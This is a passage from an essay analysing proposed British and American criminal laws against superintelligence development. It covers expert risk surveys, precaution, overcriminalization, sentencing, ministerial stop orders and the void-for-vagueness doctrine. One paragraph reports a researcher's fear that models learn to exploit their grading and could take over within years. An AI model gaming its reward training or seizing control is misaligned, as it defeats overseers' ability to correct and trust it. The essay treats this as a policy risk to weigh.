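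The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected, in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that the survey's framing favoured answers about extinction. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, defends it in its *FAQ* by noting that researchers answered four versions of the question. The median was 5% on three of them and 10% on the other. This suggests that the exact wording made little difference, but AI researchers may still be poor at forecasting AI's effects over decades.

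Kauk put the same question to 241 language models in November 2026. The median answer was 10%, and the answers varied far less than the researchers' had. A legislator should not treat them as independent evidence because, as Kauk warns, the models probably repeat what people have written. Nearly a fifth of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

Other recent surveys ask about much smaller disasters. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts in late 2025. Assuming companies and governments took no further precautions, the experts on average put the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 at 21.5% from dangerous AI capabilities and about 17% from AI systems pursuing unintended goals. But a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting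 Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or cost $100 billion. An event that killed 50 people would be a tragedy, but courts and legislatures could respond to it in the usual way.

Forecasts are much lower for outcomes closer to extinction. Saeri and colleagues cite an earlier forecasting tournament in which the estimated chance of extinction from AI this century was roughly 3%. They also cite tournament estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030, under a much stricter definition than their own (800 million deaths, for example).

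Leading researchers still disagreed about the threat in November 2026. Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, had told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He fears that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to exploit the grading. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published the same month, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it will lead to superintelligence, and they call society's ability to withstand shocks the most neglected defence.

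These disagreements matter fairly little to the case against the final run. If the risk of extinction is 5%, a law that removes one five-hundredth of it lowers the risk by 1 in 10,000. If the risk is 0.1%, the law would have to remove a tenth of it to achieve the same reduction. The argument for banning the final run therefore does not depend on tiny probabilities, and a person can doubt most of Christiano's forecast and still think the ban would avert a great many expected deaths.

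But a national law might not achieve even that much. Scher and colleagues, who want development to stop, estimate that an American pause on its own might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A British ban would presumably gain less. Both bills call for an international agreement, and much of their claimed benefit depends on reaching one. None of the surveys includes an estimate of how far threatening developers with prison would reduce the risk.

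### The cost of precaution

Sunstein has defended special precautions against disaster but has also attacked careless versions of the idea. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), he accepts the weak version, which says that a lack of decisive evidence is no reason to refuse to regulate. A strong version would forbid anything that might cause serious harm until it was proved safe. He objects that regulation can cause serious harm too, so the strong version forbids both regulating and not regulating. It would forbid the example lab's final run because the run might kill everyone, and forbid the ban because the ban might prevent a cure for cancer.

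The cures could easily change the result of the earlier calculation. If the directors' system would lead to treatments saving 500,000 lives a year and the ban delayed them by two years, a million people would die who might have lived, which is more than the 800,000 deaths the ban is expected to avert. But the directors might fail. If their chance of producing the treatments is one in ten, the expected deaths from the delay fall to 100,000, far fewer than the ban would avert. Since all of these numbers are guesses, the cures are a good reason not to treat the ban as harmless, but they do not show that it would be a mistake.

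In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein suggests treating precaution against irreversible harm as buying an option. In finance, people buy an option now so that they can choose later, when they know more. Pausing the final run delays its benefits, but the lab can still build the system if researchers find a reliable way to control it. That choice is lost once somebody has built a system that nobody can control.

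This is a good argument for a pause but a weaker one for a permanent ban, which would preserve the option of developing AI later while promising never to use it. A legislature could repeal the ban, but Scher and colleagues' proposal fits Sunstein's reasoning better, because the halt would last only until developers could proceed safely. Delay also causes irreversible harm when people die waiting for a treatment, and a wider ban would cause more of it. A law that stopped only the final run would leave companies free to use existing AI in medicine, whereas a law that also stopped much smaller projects would give up more benefits for a smaller gain in safety.

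Sunstein is writing about regulation in these works, and the weak principle does not lower the standard of proof in a criminal court. Uncertain evidence may be enough for Parliament to make a rule about training runs, but a jury would still need proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict somebody of breaking it.

### Can the stakes outweigh fairness?

Even a correct calculation of costs and benefits might not justify a conviction. Keating (2018), in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, objects that adding them up erases the distinctions between persons. He contrasts this approach with legal rules based on deontology, the view that we owe certain things to each person whatever the total. Simester and von Hirsch criticise the Standard Harms Analysis on similar grounds.

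An extreme case shows the objection most clearly. Suppose the government could frighten every other lab into stopping by framing the example lab's cleaner for the final run. This might avert more expected deaths than any honest prosecution, but it would still be a monstrous thing to do to the cleaner. Section 22 of the British draft is far less bad, but it could also deter others by convicting people who have done little wrong.

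Threshold deontologists think that such limits hold against ordinary gains but give way when the stakes are high enough. They might forbid killing one innocent person to save five but allow it to save a million. Michael Moore, who has defended such a view, compares the limit to a dam that holds back water until the water rises over the top. Baker's exception for extraordinarily grave harms works in much the same way. The death of everyone should be grave enough to override the limit if any harm is.

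Larry Alexander has objected that any threshold would be arbitrary. If it were 10,000 lives, the state would have to let 9,999 people die rather than wrong one innocent person, but could wrong that person to save 10,000. Defenders can reply that many sensible distinctions lack exact boundaries. Everest is clearly a mountain, even though nobody can say exactly when a hill becomes one.

A more serious problem for a law on AI arises if the threshold counts expected deaths. A 1 in 8,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to a million expected deaths, which would be enough to override fairness if the threshold were a million. If future generations were also counted, almost any chance would be enough, and the developer would have no more protection than under a simple weighing of harms and benefits.

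To avoid this, a threshold deontologist has to add that the disaster must be reasonably likely and that the unfair act must be needed to prevent it. Supporters of the bills will find the second requirement difficult to meet. Even if the law is about human extinction, convicting the engineer who tidied the code samples may not help prevent it. The state could have inspected the lab, cut off its computing power or prosecuted the directors. If one of these would have worked, the risk of extinction is no reason to treat the engineer unfairly.

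High stakes also cannot make a person guilty. When the state quarantines a traveller who may be carrying a deadly disease, it can admit that the traveller has done nothing wrong and make them comfortable. A conviction would falsely condemn a developer who had done nothing blameworthy, however many lives it saved. A threshold deontologist could say that the state should condemn the developer anyway, as it might tell a lie to save a city. But the state would then owe the developer an apology and probably compensation, which are both hard to reconcile with a life sentence.

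### Stopping the work or punishing people

The threat of catastrophe is therefore a more direct reason to stop dangerous work than to punish the people who do it. Sorell notes that English courts require "a real and significant risk" of further serious offending before they restrict even a convicted person's freedom with a serious crime prevention order. Suspending a training run is a much milder restriction, so a court might reasonably accept a smaller risk before ordering it.

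Many of the precautions experts have in mind would also fall well short of prison. Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to imagine that governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The estimated chance of a catastrophe fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities, and from about 17% to 9% for AI systems pursuing unintended goals. The experts may have imagined quite different measures, and 9% is still alarmingly high. But their answers give some reason to expect that ordinary regulation could greatly reduce the risks before Parliament starts imprisoning people for early steps.

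The threat of punishment can still deter people, and it can also help those who already want to comply resist pressure from others. Sorell observes that a court order may help a former gang member who wants to stay out of crime, because he can tell his old associates that he will be arrested if he rejoins them. An AI company's directors may be in a similar position. As Saeri and colleagues explain, a lab that slows down for safety bears the burden itself while everyone else shares the benefit, so its investors may object. A director who faces prison for starting the final run can give them that reason for refusing, with some assurance that rivals under the same law will have to refuse too. A fine would be less convincing, because a company expecting to make hundreds of billions of dollars might treat it as a business expense.

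The danger of catastrophic, irreversible harm is a reason to threaten prison for deliberately starting a forbidden run or defying an order to stop one. Directors who do either of these things know what the law forbids and why, so punishing them need not be unfair. The danger is a much weaker reason to threaten someone who rents out chips or improves a flaw-finding model, because officials can intervene before that work leads to a final run.

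## How much criminal law would be too much?

If officials can interrupt a lab's early work before it leads to anything dangerous, it is not obvious why that work also has to be a crime. Critics of overcriminalization have similar doubts about many modern laws. The American philosopher Douglas Husak, who published the first book on the subject in 2008, warns in *Six Questions About Overcriminalization* (2022) against measuring the problem by counting statutes. American federal law contained 183 offences in 1873, and by some estimates Congress has now created more than 4,500, but thousands of offences could all be sensible, and even a single one could be terrible. He thinks the better complaint is that a state too often uses criminal law on problems it could deal with in other ways.

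Husak notes that legislators have come to especially favour laws that punish people for creating risks and laws that forbid what another law already forbids. ControlAI's draft contains both kinds. Letting a model plan and run its own experiments would be an offence under section 14 and would also count as facilitating superintelligence under section 7, which carries the same maximum sentence.

### Husak's tests

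Green, in *Is There Too Much Criminal Law?*, a review of Husak's book, sets out the seven tests that Husak thinks a criminal law must pass:

1. The law must aim to prevent a non-trivial harm or evil.
2. The conduct must be wrongful.
3. Offenders must deserve punishment, and must get no more than they deserve.
4. The burden of proof lies on those who want the law.
5. The state must have a substantial and legitimate interest in the matter.
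6. The law must directly advance that interest, and there must be evidence that it will.
7. The law must be no more extensive than necessary.

Husak explains the burden of proof with a law against eating doughnuts. The freedom to eat doughnuts is not worth much, so a modest gain in public health might justify taxing them or banning advertisements for them. Imprisoning people who eat them would need a far better reason, because people care much more about staying out of prison than about doughnuts. Similarly, a lab's interest in renting more chips is mostly commercial, so Parliament needs only a modest reason to regulate the rentals but a much stronger one to imprison the lab's directors.

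Both bills easily pass the tests about harm and the state's interest, since preventing human extinction is clearly a substantial interest. That may be a weakness in the tests. In *Overcriminalization as vulnerable citizenship*, the legal scholar Peter Ramsay argues that new British terrorism and money-laundering offences are also compatible with Husak's theory, once we see them as protecting people who are vulnerable to crime. The theory might then legitimate the laws Husak hoped to limit. When extinction is at stake, the tests that could still count against an offence are whether it would actually help and whether a narrower one would be enough.

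Husak sets further conditions for offences that punish risk. As Lee describes them, the risk must be substantial, the state must be entitled to punish someone who caused the same harm intentionally and directly, and the offender must be culpable with regard to that harm. Section 14 fails the last condition because the prosecution would only have to prove that the developer meant to do the research, not that the developer knew of any danger.

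Ashworth and Zedner (2014), in *Preventive Justice*, propose similar restraints on preventive offences. They want criminal law to be a last resort and each offence to target a specific wrong. They also hold that the case for an offence weakens as the conduct gets more remote from the harm and as the harm gets less serious. These two considerations conflict for early AI development, since the conduct is extremely remote from an extremely serious harm. Even so, Ashworth and Zedner would not accept a weak mental element just because the harm is serious. According to Lee, they think the British offences of encouraging terrorism and spreading terrorist publications go too far because a person can commit them recklessly.

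Green would add a test that weighs a law's harms against its benefits, since a law could pass all seven of Husak's tests and still do more harm than good. Investigations and trials are expensive, and prison also hurts prisoners' families. Few people understand the most advanced AI models, so an expert who spends a month on the prosecution of a minor developer can't spend it inspecting a large laboratory.

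### Research done by AI systems

AI systems now write most of the leading laboratories' code and do a growing share of their research, so Section 14 would affect much of these companies' daily work. The draft's examples of automated AI research include generating training data, designing the feedback a model learns from, testing models, and choosing which experiments to run.

Staff approval before each material stage would keep this work lawful, so the burden depends partly on how often a new stage begins. Suppose the example lab's model changes direction fifty times in a night and a researcher needs ten minutes to review each change. Reviewing one night's work would take more than eight hours, and the model would have to wait for each decision. The lab could comply, but it would lose much of the speed that made automation attractive, which is presumably what ControlAI intends.

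The lab could also comply without reviewing anything. The draft's definition of precursor skills disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but its definition of automated research has no such words. An employee who clicked "approve" all night without reading would apparently keep the lab within the law without making anyone safer.

The offence would cover some safety research too. A model that designs and runs its own tests for dangerous behaviour in other models does research of a kind on ControlAI's list, and section 14 contains no exception for it. Because this part of the draft binds the Crown, the government's AI Security Institute would probably need the same approvals.

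Section 14 also sets no minimum size. The draft defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify. A hospital statistician might use a program that tries thousands of designs for a small model that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, and keeps the best one. If the program counts as an AI system, the statistician may have committed a crime with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The statistician would have to rely on the court to avoid that result. A sensible court would look for a way to do so, and could point out that the draft's wider category covers only objectives that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or more feasible.

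ControlAI could reply that automated research is the step most likely to make AI improve faster than anyone can check, so a broad rule is worth some inconvenience. That is a good reason for a rule, but Husak's last test requires the narrowest rule that would be equally effective. Lee repeats Husak's example of a law punishing all drug users because drug use is said to increase child abuse. A narrower law would apply only to drug users who have young children. Section 14 could likewise apply only to research on very large models, exempt safety testing, and require the person who approves each stage to understand it.

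### Can a model defend computers without learning to attack them?

Restricting a model's hacking ability would also make it less useful to defenders. A large program may contain thousands of suspected flaws, and engineers often find out which ones matter by showing that an attack works. If the model can't attempt the attack, they have a long list of suspected flaws and little idea which to fix first.

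Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, has shown that a developer can limit a model's hacking skills. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model scored 33%, so the filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement. The rest presumably came from more general abilities, such as programming.

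ControlAI seems to have expected this problem. Its draft would also require precautions against other capabilities likely to bring "transferable gains" in a precursor skill. Programming is an obvious example, and one of the main things people use AI for. Limiting a model's programming ability would reduce its usefulness far more than removing some hacking manuals from its training data.

A British company that did exactly what Moonshot did might still face criminal liability, even if it followed every filtering rule. Suppose its new model scored 81% where the old one had scored 33%. That is surely a material improvement, so on a charge of recklessness, section 8(2) would create a presumption of substantial risk. The company's filtering would help it show that it had taken care, but the presumption would put it at a disadvantage from the start of the trial.

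A ban on making strong hacking models would hurt defenders more than attackers. Moonshot published the model's weights in November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), so a criminal in Britain can download them whatever Parliament does. British security firms would obey the law and have to use either weaker British models or foreign ones. A rule about who may use such a model would do less damage, because security teams could pass a check that anonymous customers would fail.

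### Life imprisonment and the corporate death penalty

The two bills would treat the example lab's directors as follows:

| What the lab does | Maximum sentence in the British draft | Maximum sentence in the US proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Rents a large amount of compute | No offence in itself | No offence in itself |
| Trains the flaw-finding model | Life | 20 years, if the run breaks the pause |
| Lets the model run its own experiments | Life | Unclear |
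| Starts the final training run | Life | 20 years |
| Defies an official order to stop | Two years for the defiance itself | Not covered in the sponsors' summary |

A long prison sentence for the final run is defensible if the directors knew what they were risking, because exposing everyone alive to a substantial risk of death is about as serious as endangerment can be.

Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person who makes a hacking tool and intends criminals to use it faces at most two years in prison. It is hard to believe that someone who improves the flaw-finding model's hacking ability in order to patch software could deserve life in prison. The sentence for automated research is also hard to defend, because the whole offence may be letting a model continue overnight without a signature.

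The British draft's strangest feature is its treatment of directors who defy an order to stop. They have been clearly warned and can't claim to have misunderstood the law. Yet the maximum sentence for defying a suspension notice or an emergency direction is two years, unless the prosecution also proves one of the main offences. A director who obeyed every order but let a model choose its own experiments could in theory get a much longer sentence than one who ignored an emergency direction.

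Supporters could answer that the maximum sentence is only for the worst cases, and that a judge would have to consider factors such as the offender's role and seniority. But high maximums also influence cases that never go to trial. Green mentions Husak's complaint that American plea bargaining favours the prosecution at every stage. An engineer with a good defence may still plead guilty to a minor charge if the alternative is a trial with a possible sentence of 20 years.

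Companies convicted under the US proposal would face what its sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that would force a company to dissolve, cancel its charter and permanently stop doing business. Something similar happened to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after a jury convicted it in 2002 of obstructing the investigation into Enron. It had about 28,000 employees in the United States, most of whom had never worked on Enron's accounts. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm was left.

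Dissolving a laboratory would also leave its engineers looking for work, perhaps at a less careful rival. And a prosecutor might hesitate to destroy a company whose email or search engine millions of people use. A prosecutor is much more likely to ask for the British draft's less drastic penalty, a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

President Trump has also objected to overcriminalization. His executive order of May 2025, *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*, discourages criminal enforcement of rules written by federal agencies. It describes prosecution as most appropriate for people who know what a rule forbids and choose to break it. The order does not prevent Congress from creating crimes, and it makes an exception for national security, so it would not block Sanders and Casar's main ban. Its standard is still a good one for the rules their new department would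 write. It would support prosecuting directors who knowingly broke the pause, but not an employee who had never heard of the rule.

### Would harsh penalties stop the work?

Husak's demand for evidence is hard to meet for a new kind of crime, because nobody can have studied its effects. The best evidence comes from other crimes. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the American criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the research and found that the likelihood of getting caught deters people much more reliably than the length of the sentence. A director who faces a 1 in 2 chance of two years in prison can expect to serve a year on average, compared with about ten weeks for one who faces a 1 in 100 chance of 20 years.

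The final run does well by this standard because such a large project would be hard to hide. Automated research does badly because an experiment that a researcher approved looks the same from outside as one that nobody approved, and the evidence is in the lab's own records. The draft would therefore make life imprisonment a possible penalty for an offence that inspectors would often miss.

AI companies may respond to incentives better than burglars do, since they employ lawyers to work out the risks. But Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues reviewed studies on corporate crime in *What Works?* (2016) and found that a mix of measures worked best, and that regular inspections combined with education or cooperation looked promising. These findings are encouraging for the inspections in ControlAI's draft, but give much less support to relying on long prison sentences.

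Fines alone could easily be too weak. A company that expected a forbidden project to earn £100 billion would go ahead even if it thought there was an even chance of a £5 billion fine. A young laboratory might have billions of pounds from investors but no sales. Ten per cent of its sales would then be zero, so the most it could lose would be £18 million, plus its models and equipment. Supporters of prison sentences are right that the directors of such a company need to face a personal penalty.

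A ban could also move the work instead of stopping it. Husak argues that drug laws lead some users to switch to other drugs, and that legislators rarely take this into account. An AI laboratory could similarly move abroad. Section 38 of the British draft exempts work carried out wholly outside the United Kingdom. A laboratory that ran its chips in Texas but kept its managers in London might still be covered, because work counts as British if a substantial part of its organisation takes place in the United Kingdom. But if it moved its managers too, the law would no longer apply to it, and British inspectors would no longer see what it was doing.

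Without an international agreement, the early crimes would mostly bind companies willing to stay in Britain and be inspected. Supporters of the bill know this. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, have asked the prime minister to use Britain's presidency of the G20 next year to pursue such an agreement. Parliament could deal with some of this uncertainty by making the offences expire after, say, three years unless it renewed them. The draft requires ministers to review their assessment of the precautions every six months, but it sets no expiry date for the crimes.

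### How early crimes spread

Critics of preventive offences worry that legislators and courts will keep widening them, and Spanish law gives them good reason to. Alonso Rimo found that a person in Spain can get up to five years in prison for possessing a document, even one he hasn't read, in order to indoctrinate himself to commit a terrorist offence. Alonso Rimo describes some of these cases as "preparing to prepare for preparation", because the intended offence may itself be preparatory, such as recruiting.

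The courts have widened the law as well. They convicted rappers and Twitter users of glorifying terrorism for lyrics and slogans that, in Alonso Rimo's view, were very unlikely to cause any. Spain had hardly used offences of this kind in the previous two centuries, but glorification is now among its most commonly applied terrorism offences. Sentences have risen too. Franco's code of 1944 set a maximum of six months for shouting in public to incite rebellion. The present code allows up to three years, and sometimes six, for strengthening other people's resolve to commit public disorder.

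Britain has widened its terrorism law in a similar way, for example by making it an offence to view certain material online. Lee quotes the legal scholars Jacqueline Hodgson and Victor Tadros, who think such offences help the police as much by permitting searches and arrests as by producing convictions. Section 25 of ControlAI's draft would work partly in this way, since inspectors who reasonably suspected automated research could enter a laboratory, copy its data and test its models. Those powers may be sensible, but a legislature can grant them without creating a crime punishable by life imprisonment.

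Terrorism is an imperfect comparison, because few people have the money and equipment to train advanced models, so an AI law is unlikely to catch many people at first. But computing gets cheaper. A training run of 10²⁵ operations is now a project for a large company, and in ten years a university department might be able to afford one. A law written for a handful of companies could then cover thousands of people without any amendment.

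Ministers could also widen the British offence on purpose, because the draft lets them add precursor skills by regulation if both Houses of Parliament approve. MPs can accept or reject such regulations but cannot normally amend them. Each new skill would widen the main offence too.

Ramsay (2013), in *Democratic limits to preventive criminal law*, objects to pre-emptive offences on democratic grounds. He argues that representatives can speak for the people only if the people are politically independent of the government, and that these offences undermine that independence. This might happen through surveillance. If the law punishes what people might do next, officials have a reason to watch them while they are doing nothing wrong, and people used to being watched may become more careful about opposing the government.

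This worry is serious for academics and small developers, some of whom will want to criticise the government's AI policy, but less serious for the largest companies, which already have plenty of political influence. Supporters of the bills can also reply that a system able to overpower the government, the army and the police would end self-government, so a ban on building one might protect the independence Ramsay cares about. That seems right for the final run, but it doesn't justify watching everyone who improves a model's ability to trade shares.

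### Could orders to stop replace the early crimes?

Two sections of ControlAI's draft may make it unnecessary to treat early AI development as a crime. Under section 26, a minister could issue a suspension notice if they reasonably believed that someone had broken the law or was likely to, and that continuing an activity carried a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. Section 29 would allow an emergency direction even if nobody had broken the law. The minister would have to reasonably believe that a precursor skill had reached, or was approaching, a level that posed a material risk to national security. Either order could require a lab to stop work or switch off its machines.

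Other politicians have proposed similar powers without making a wide range of early AI development a crime. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes an American bill, sponsored by a Democrat and a Republican, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models. Companies would also have to report incidents and build the means to switch their models off. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of a power to order a stop and weak controls on training and on companies' internal use of models. Sobel himself has supported emergency powers in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

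A minister can't use these powers to stop a project she hasn't heard about. An emergency direction also depends on evidence about a model's skills, and a model might improve sharply between tests. If the final run could produce something uncontrollable, waiting for a minister to notice would be reckless, so there is a strong case for a crime that applies to that run before a minister issues any order.

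The earlier steps are easier to handle. A law could require companies to tell the government before they start large projects or hand research over to AI systems, and could set prison terms for people who deliberately hide either. The draft already has a two-year offence for concealing some kinds of information. A company that honestly reported its flaw-finding model would commit no crime by training it, and officials could still halt the work if a test went badly. This would be a much narrower use of criminal law than section 14 and would give companies less reason to hide their work.

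Some philosophers would deny that a milder method is always better. Lee says that Simester and von Hirsch think criminal law exists partly to condemn wrongdoing, so a state may use it even where another measure would prevent more harm. But this defence only works for conduct that deserves condemnation. It supports convicting directors who secretly start a final run, but not the hospital statistician, who has done nothing to condemn.

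Relying on orders would carry its own risk, because a minister would not have to prove anything to a jury. ControlAI's draft limits an emergency direction to six months, and the minister must explain any renewal to Parliament and consider whether a milder measure would do. A suspension notice has none of these limits and lasts for as long as the minister specifies. The draft provides no appeal, so a laboratory's main recourse would be judicial review. If Parliament dropped the early crimes and relied on suspension notices, it would need to add a time limit and a right of appeal, or a minister could close a company for years based on a reasonable belief.

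## How clear must a criminal offence be?

The legality principle allows the state to punish people only under a law that was clear and in force when they acted. This protects people because they have to work out from a criminal law's wording what they may not do, whereas a company that receives a suspension notice learns from it which work it has to stop.

The most familiar part of the legality principle is the ban on retroactive crimes. If Parliament outlaws something in June, prosecutors can't charge people who did it in May. The US Constitution and Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights both contain this ban. Judges can get around it by stretching old offences. In *Shaw v DPP* (1961), the House of Lords upheld a man's conviction for conspiracy to corrupt public morals because he had published a directory of prostitutes, although many lawyers doubted that the crime existed.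 In 1972, the Lords said they had no power to create new offences.

The principle also requires fair warning, since a law can be in force and still be too unclear for people to know how to obey it. In *Lanzetta v. New Jersey* (1939), a case about a state law against being a "gangster", the U.S. Supreme Court held that nobody should have to guess what a criminal statute means at the risk of their liberty.

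Finally, the principle limits official discretion. If a town made it a crime to behave unacceptably, a police officer could arrest anyone he disliked and think of a reason afterwards. The officer would in effect be writing the law, which is the legislature's job. In *United States v. Davis* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court therefore based the American rule against vague crimes on the separation of powers as well as on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal treatment.

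### The American test

American courts strike down a criminal law as void for vagueness if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it encourages arbitrary enforcement. The classic statement about notice comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926). Oklahoma required state contractors to pay at least the "current rate of per diem wages in the locality", and each day's breach was punishable by up to six months in prison. A company building bridges near the town of Cleveland paid some labourers $3.20 a day. The state's labour commissioner said the current rate was $3.60, but his survey of local employers had found wages between $3.00 and $4.05.

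The Court held that a law is too vague if people of common intelligence must guess at its meaning and would differ about how to apply it. Oklahoma had no single current wage rate, and two people would be unlikely to agree on where the bridge's locality ended. The company could have complied safely by paying everyone the highest wage in the survey, but the legislature had not required that, and the judges saw no way to tell which wage it had meant.

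The U.S. Supreme Court gave equal weight to arbitrary enforcement in *Papachristou v. City of Jacksonville* (1972). The city's vagrancy ordinance covered "rogues and vagabonds", "habitual loafers" and people strolling about without a lawful purpose. Police arrested two white women and two black men who were driving from a restaurant to a nightclub, and charged them with "prowling by auto", an offence the ordinance did not mention. Florida's courts had defended such laws as a way to prevent crime. The justices replied that it was too precarious to presume that people who loaf or look suspicious will become criminals. They refused to excuse a vague offence on the ground that it might stop a crime early, though they did not reject every preventive offence.

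In the same year, the Court upheld an ordinance in *Grayned v. City of Rockford* that banned deliberate noise next to a school if it "disturbs or tends to disturb" lessons. Police had used it against demonstrators outside a high school. The Court remarked that nobody can expect mathematical certainty from words. A year earlier, it had struck down a similarly loose-sounding Cincinnati ordinance against gathering on a pavement and annoying passers-by. The difference is that people can judge whether a noise is disrupting a class, while annoyance depends on who happens to walk past.

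*Kolender v. Lawson* (1983) made enforcement the more important half of the vagueness test. California law required people whom the police stopped on suspicion to give "credible and reliable" identification. Police had detained or arrested Edward Lawson under it about 15 times in less than two years. Lawyers defending the law conceded that one officer might accept a name and address from a jogger without papers, while another might also question him about his route. The U.S. Supreme Court struck the law down because it gave the police almost complete discretion. The Court accepted that crime was a weighty concern but held that it could not excuse a vague law.

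The opinion also noted that more precise wording was possible and practical in Lawson's case. California could have listed acceptable documents. A legislature might therefore get more latitude on a subject that is hard to define, though the Court did not say how much.

These rulings are hard to apply. The law professor Joel Johnson (2023) complains that the official test hardly explains past decisions and gives little guidance for future ones. The justices in *Connally* had already admitted that the difference between valid and invalid laws was sometimes hard to state. A lawyer advising a client would probably learn more from comparing the facts of past cases than from the test.

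### Specialists and people who know what they are doing

Courts tolerate more vagueness when a law applies only to a trade. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), an Illinois village required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". A shop that displayed pipes and clips near books and magazines about drugs argued that it could not tell which items the law covered. The Court upheld the ordinance, partly because businesses can be expected to read the relevant laws before they act and can often ask officials to clarify them. In *Connally*, the Court had also accepted technical terms that the people covered by a law understand well enough to apply.

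This leniency has limits. The ordinance in *Hoffman Estates* carried only fines, and the Court tolerates less vagueness when the penalties are criminal. In *Papachristou*, the Court gave business regulation more leeway only where the restricted acts fall into a narrow category. Chemists can be expected to know what a solvent is, but they could not learn from any training what "unacceptable chemistry" meant.

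A loosely worded offence is also fairer if prosecutors must prove a mental element. *Boyce Motor Lines v. United States* (1952) arose after a lorry carrying a flammable chemical exploded in the Holland Tunnel in New York. Federal rules required drivers of such loads to avoid tunnels and crowded streets "so far as practicable". The Court thought this loosely worded rule was fair enough because prosecutors had to prove that the company had knowingly broken it. It added that someone who deliberately goes very close to forbidden conduct takes the risk of committing the offence.

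According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law* (2025), one court reasoned that a person cannot logically lack notice if the prosecution must prove that they should have known their conduct was unlawful. This reasoning works only when the law requires knowledge of something definite. If a law forbids intentionally charging an unreasonable price, the word "intentionally" excuses a shopkeeper who misprints a label, but one who means to charge £4 for a loaf still has no idea whether a jury will think that unreasonable.

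### Complaining on behalf of other people

Most American defendants who argue that a law is vague must show that it is unclear about their own conduct, not just other people's. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), a group of Americans wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which the US government lists as a terrorist organisation, how to settle disputes peacefully under international law. Congress had made it a crime to knowingly give such groups "training" or "expert advice or assistance". The group pointed to activities that might or might not count, but the Court rejected its vagueness argument because the law plainly covered what it planned to do.

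A law can also be clear enough in general but too vague as applied to one defendant. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a ban on drugs "substantially similar" to ones already controlled. A court found it too vague as applied to defendants whose substance had no scientific consensus on whether it was chemically analogous. In another case, a law let people have machine guns "by or under the authority of" a police department. The court found it too vague as applied to a state police force's lead rifle instructor, because no reasonable officer in that job could have known whether his supervisor's approval was enough.

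Courts prefer to interpret an unclear law narrowly rather than strike it down. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the former chief executive of Enron argued that a law against depriving people of "honest services" was too vague. The US Supreme Court kept the law but limited it to bribes and kickbacks, which it had always mainly covered. Skilling had taken neither, so the law did not apply to his conduct.

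### Judging the risk of an imaginary crime

In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down part of a federal statute. Samuel Johnson had pleaded guilty to possessing a gun as a convicted felon, which normally carried up to ten years in prison but carried at least 15 if he had three earlier convictions for a "violent felony". Congress had listed burglary, arson, extortion and crimes using explosives as violent felonies, and added any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". The question was whether that phrase, known as the residual clause, covered Johnson's earlier conviction for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun.

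Earlier rulings had told judges to ignore what a defendant had actually done in committing the previous crime. For each type of crime, a judge had to take three steps:

1. Imagine how people ordinarily commit it.
2. Estimate how likely it is that somebody gets hurt in that ordinary case, including afterwards.
3. Decide whether this is risky enough, using the four listed crimes as a guide.

Judges could not agree on the ordinary case. When the Court considered attempted burglary in 2007, the majority pictured a householder chasing the burglar, leading to a violent struggle. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, pictured someone shouting "Who's there?" from a window and the burglar running away. Connecticut's offence of rioting in prison covered taking part in any organised disobedience, so a judge would have to decide whether the ordinary case was a full riot or a food fight.

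The listed crimes were a poor guide to how much risk was enough. An ordinary burglary might involve an occupied house at night or an empty one in the afternoon. For the shotgun, the judges could not tell whether to count only the chance of it going off by accident or also the chance of its owner later committing a crime with it. Scalia, now writing for the majority, asked "how remote is too remote?" and found no answer in the clause.

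He thought either uncertainty might have been tolerable alone, but together they forced judges to guess. The Court had decided four cases on the clause since 2007 and kept changing its approach. Lower courts disagreed about what they were supposed to measure.

The government argued that some crimes are obviously dangerous, so the clause must have some clear meaning. Scalia answered that a law can be unconstitutionally vague even if it clearly covers some cases. In 1921 the Court had struck down a ban on "unjust or unreasonable" grocery prices, although a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would clearly be unreasonable.

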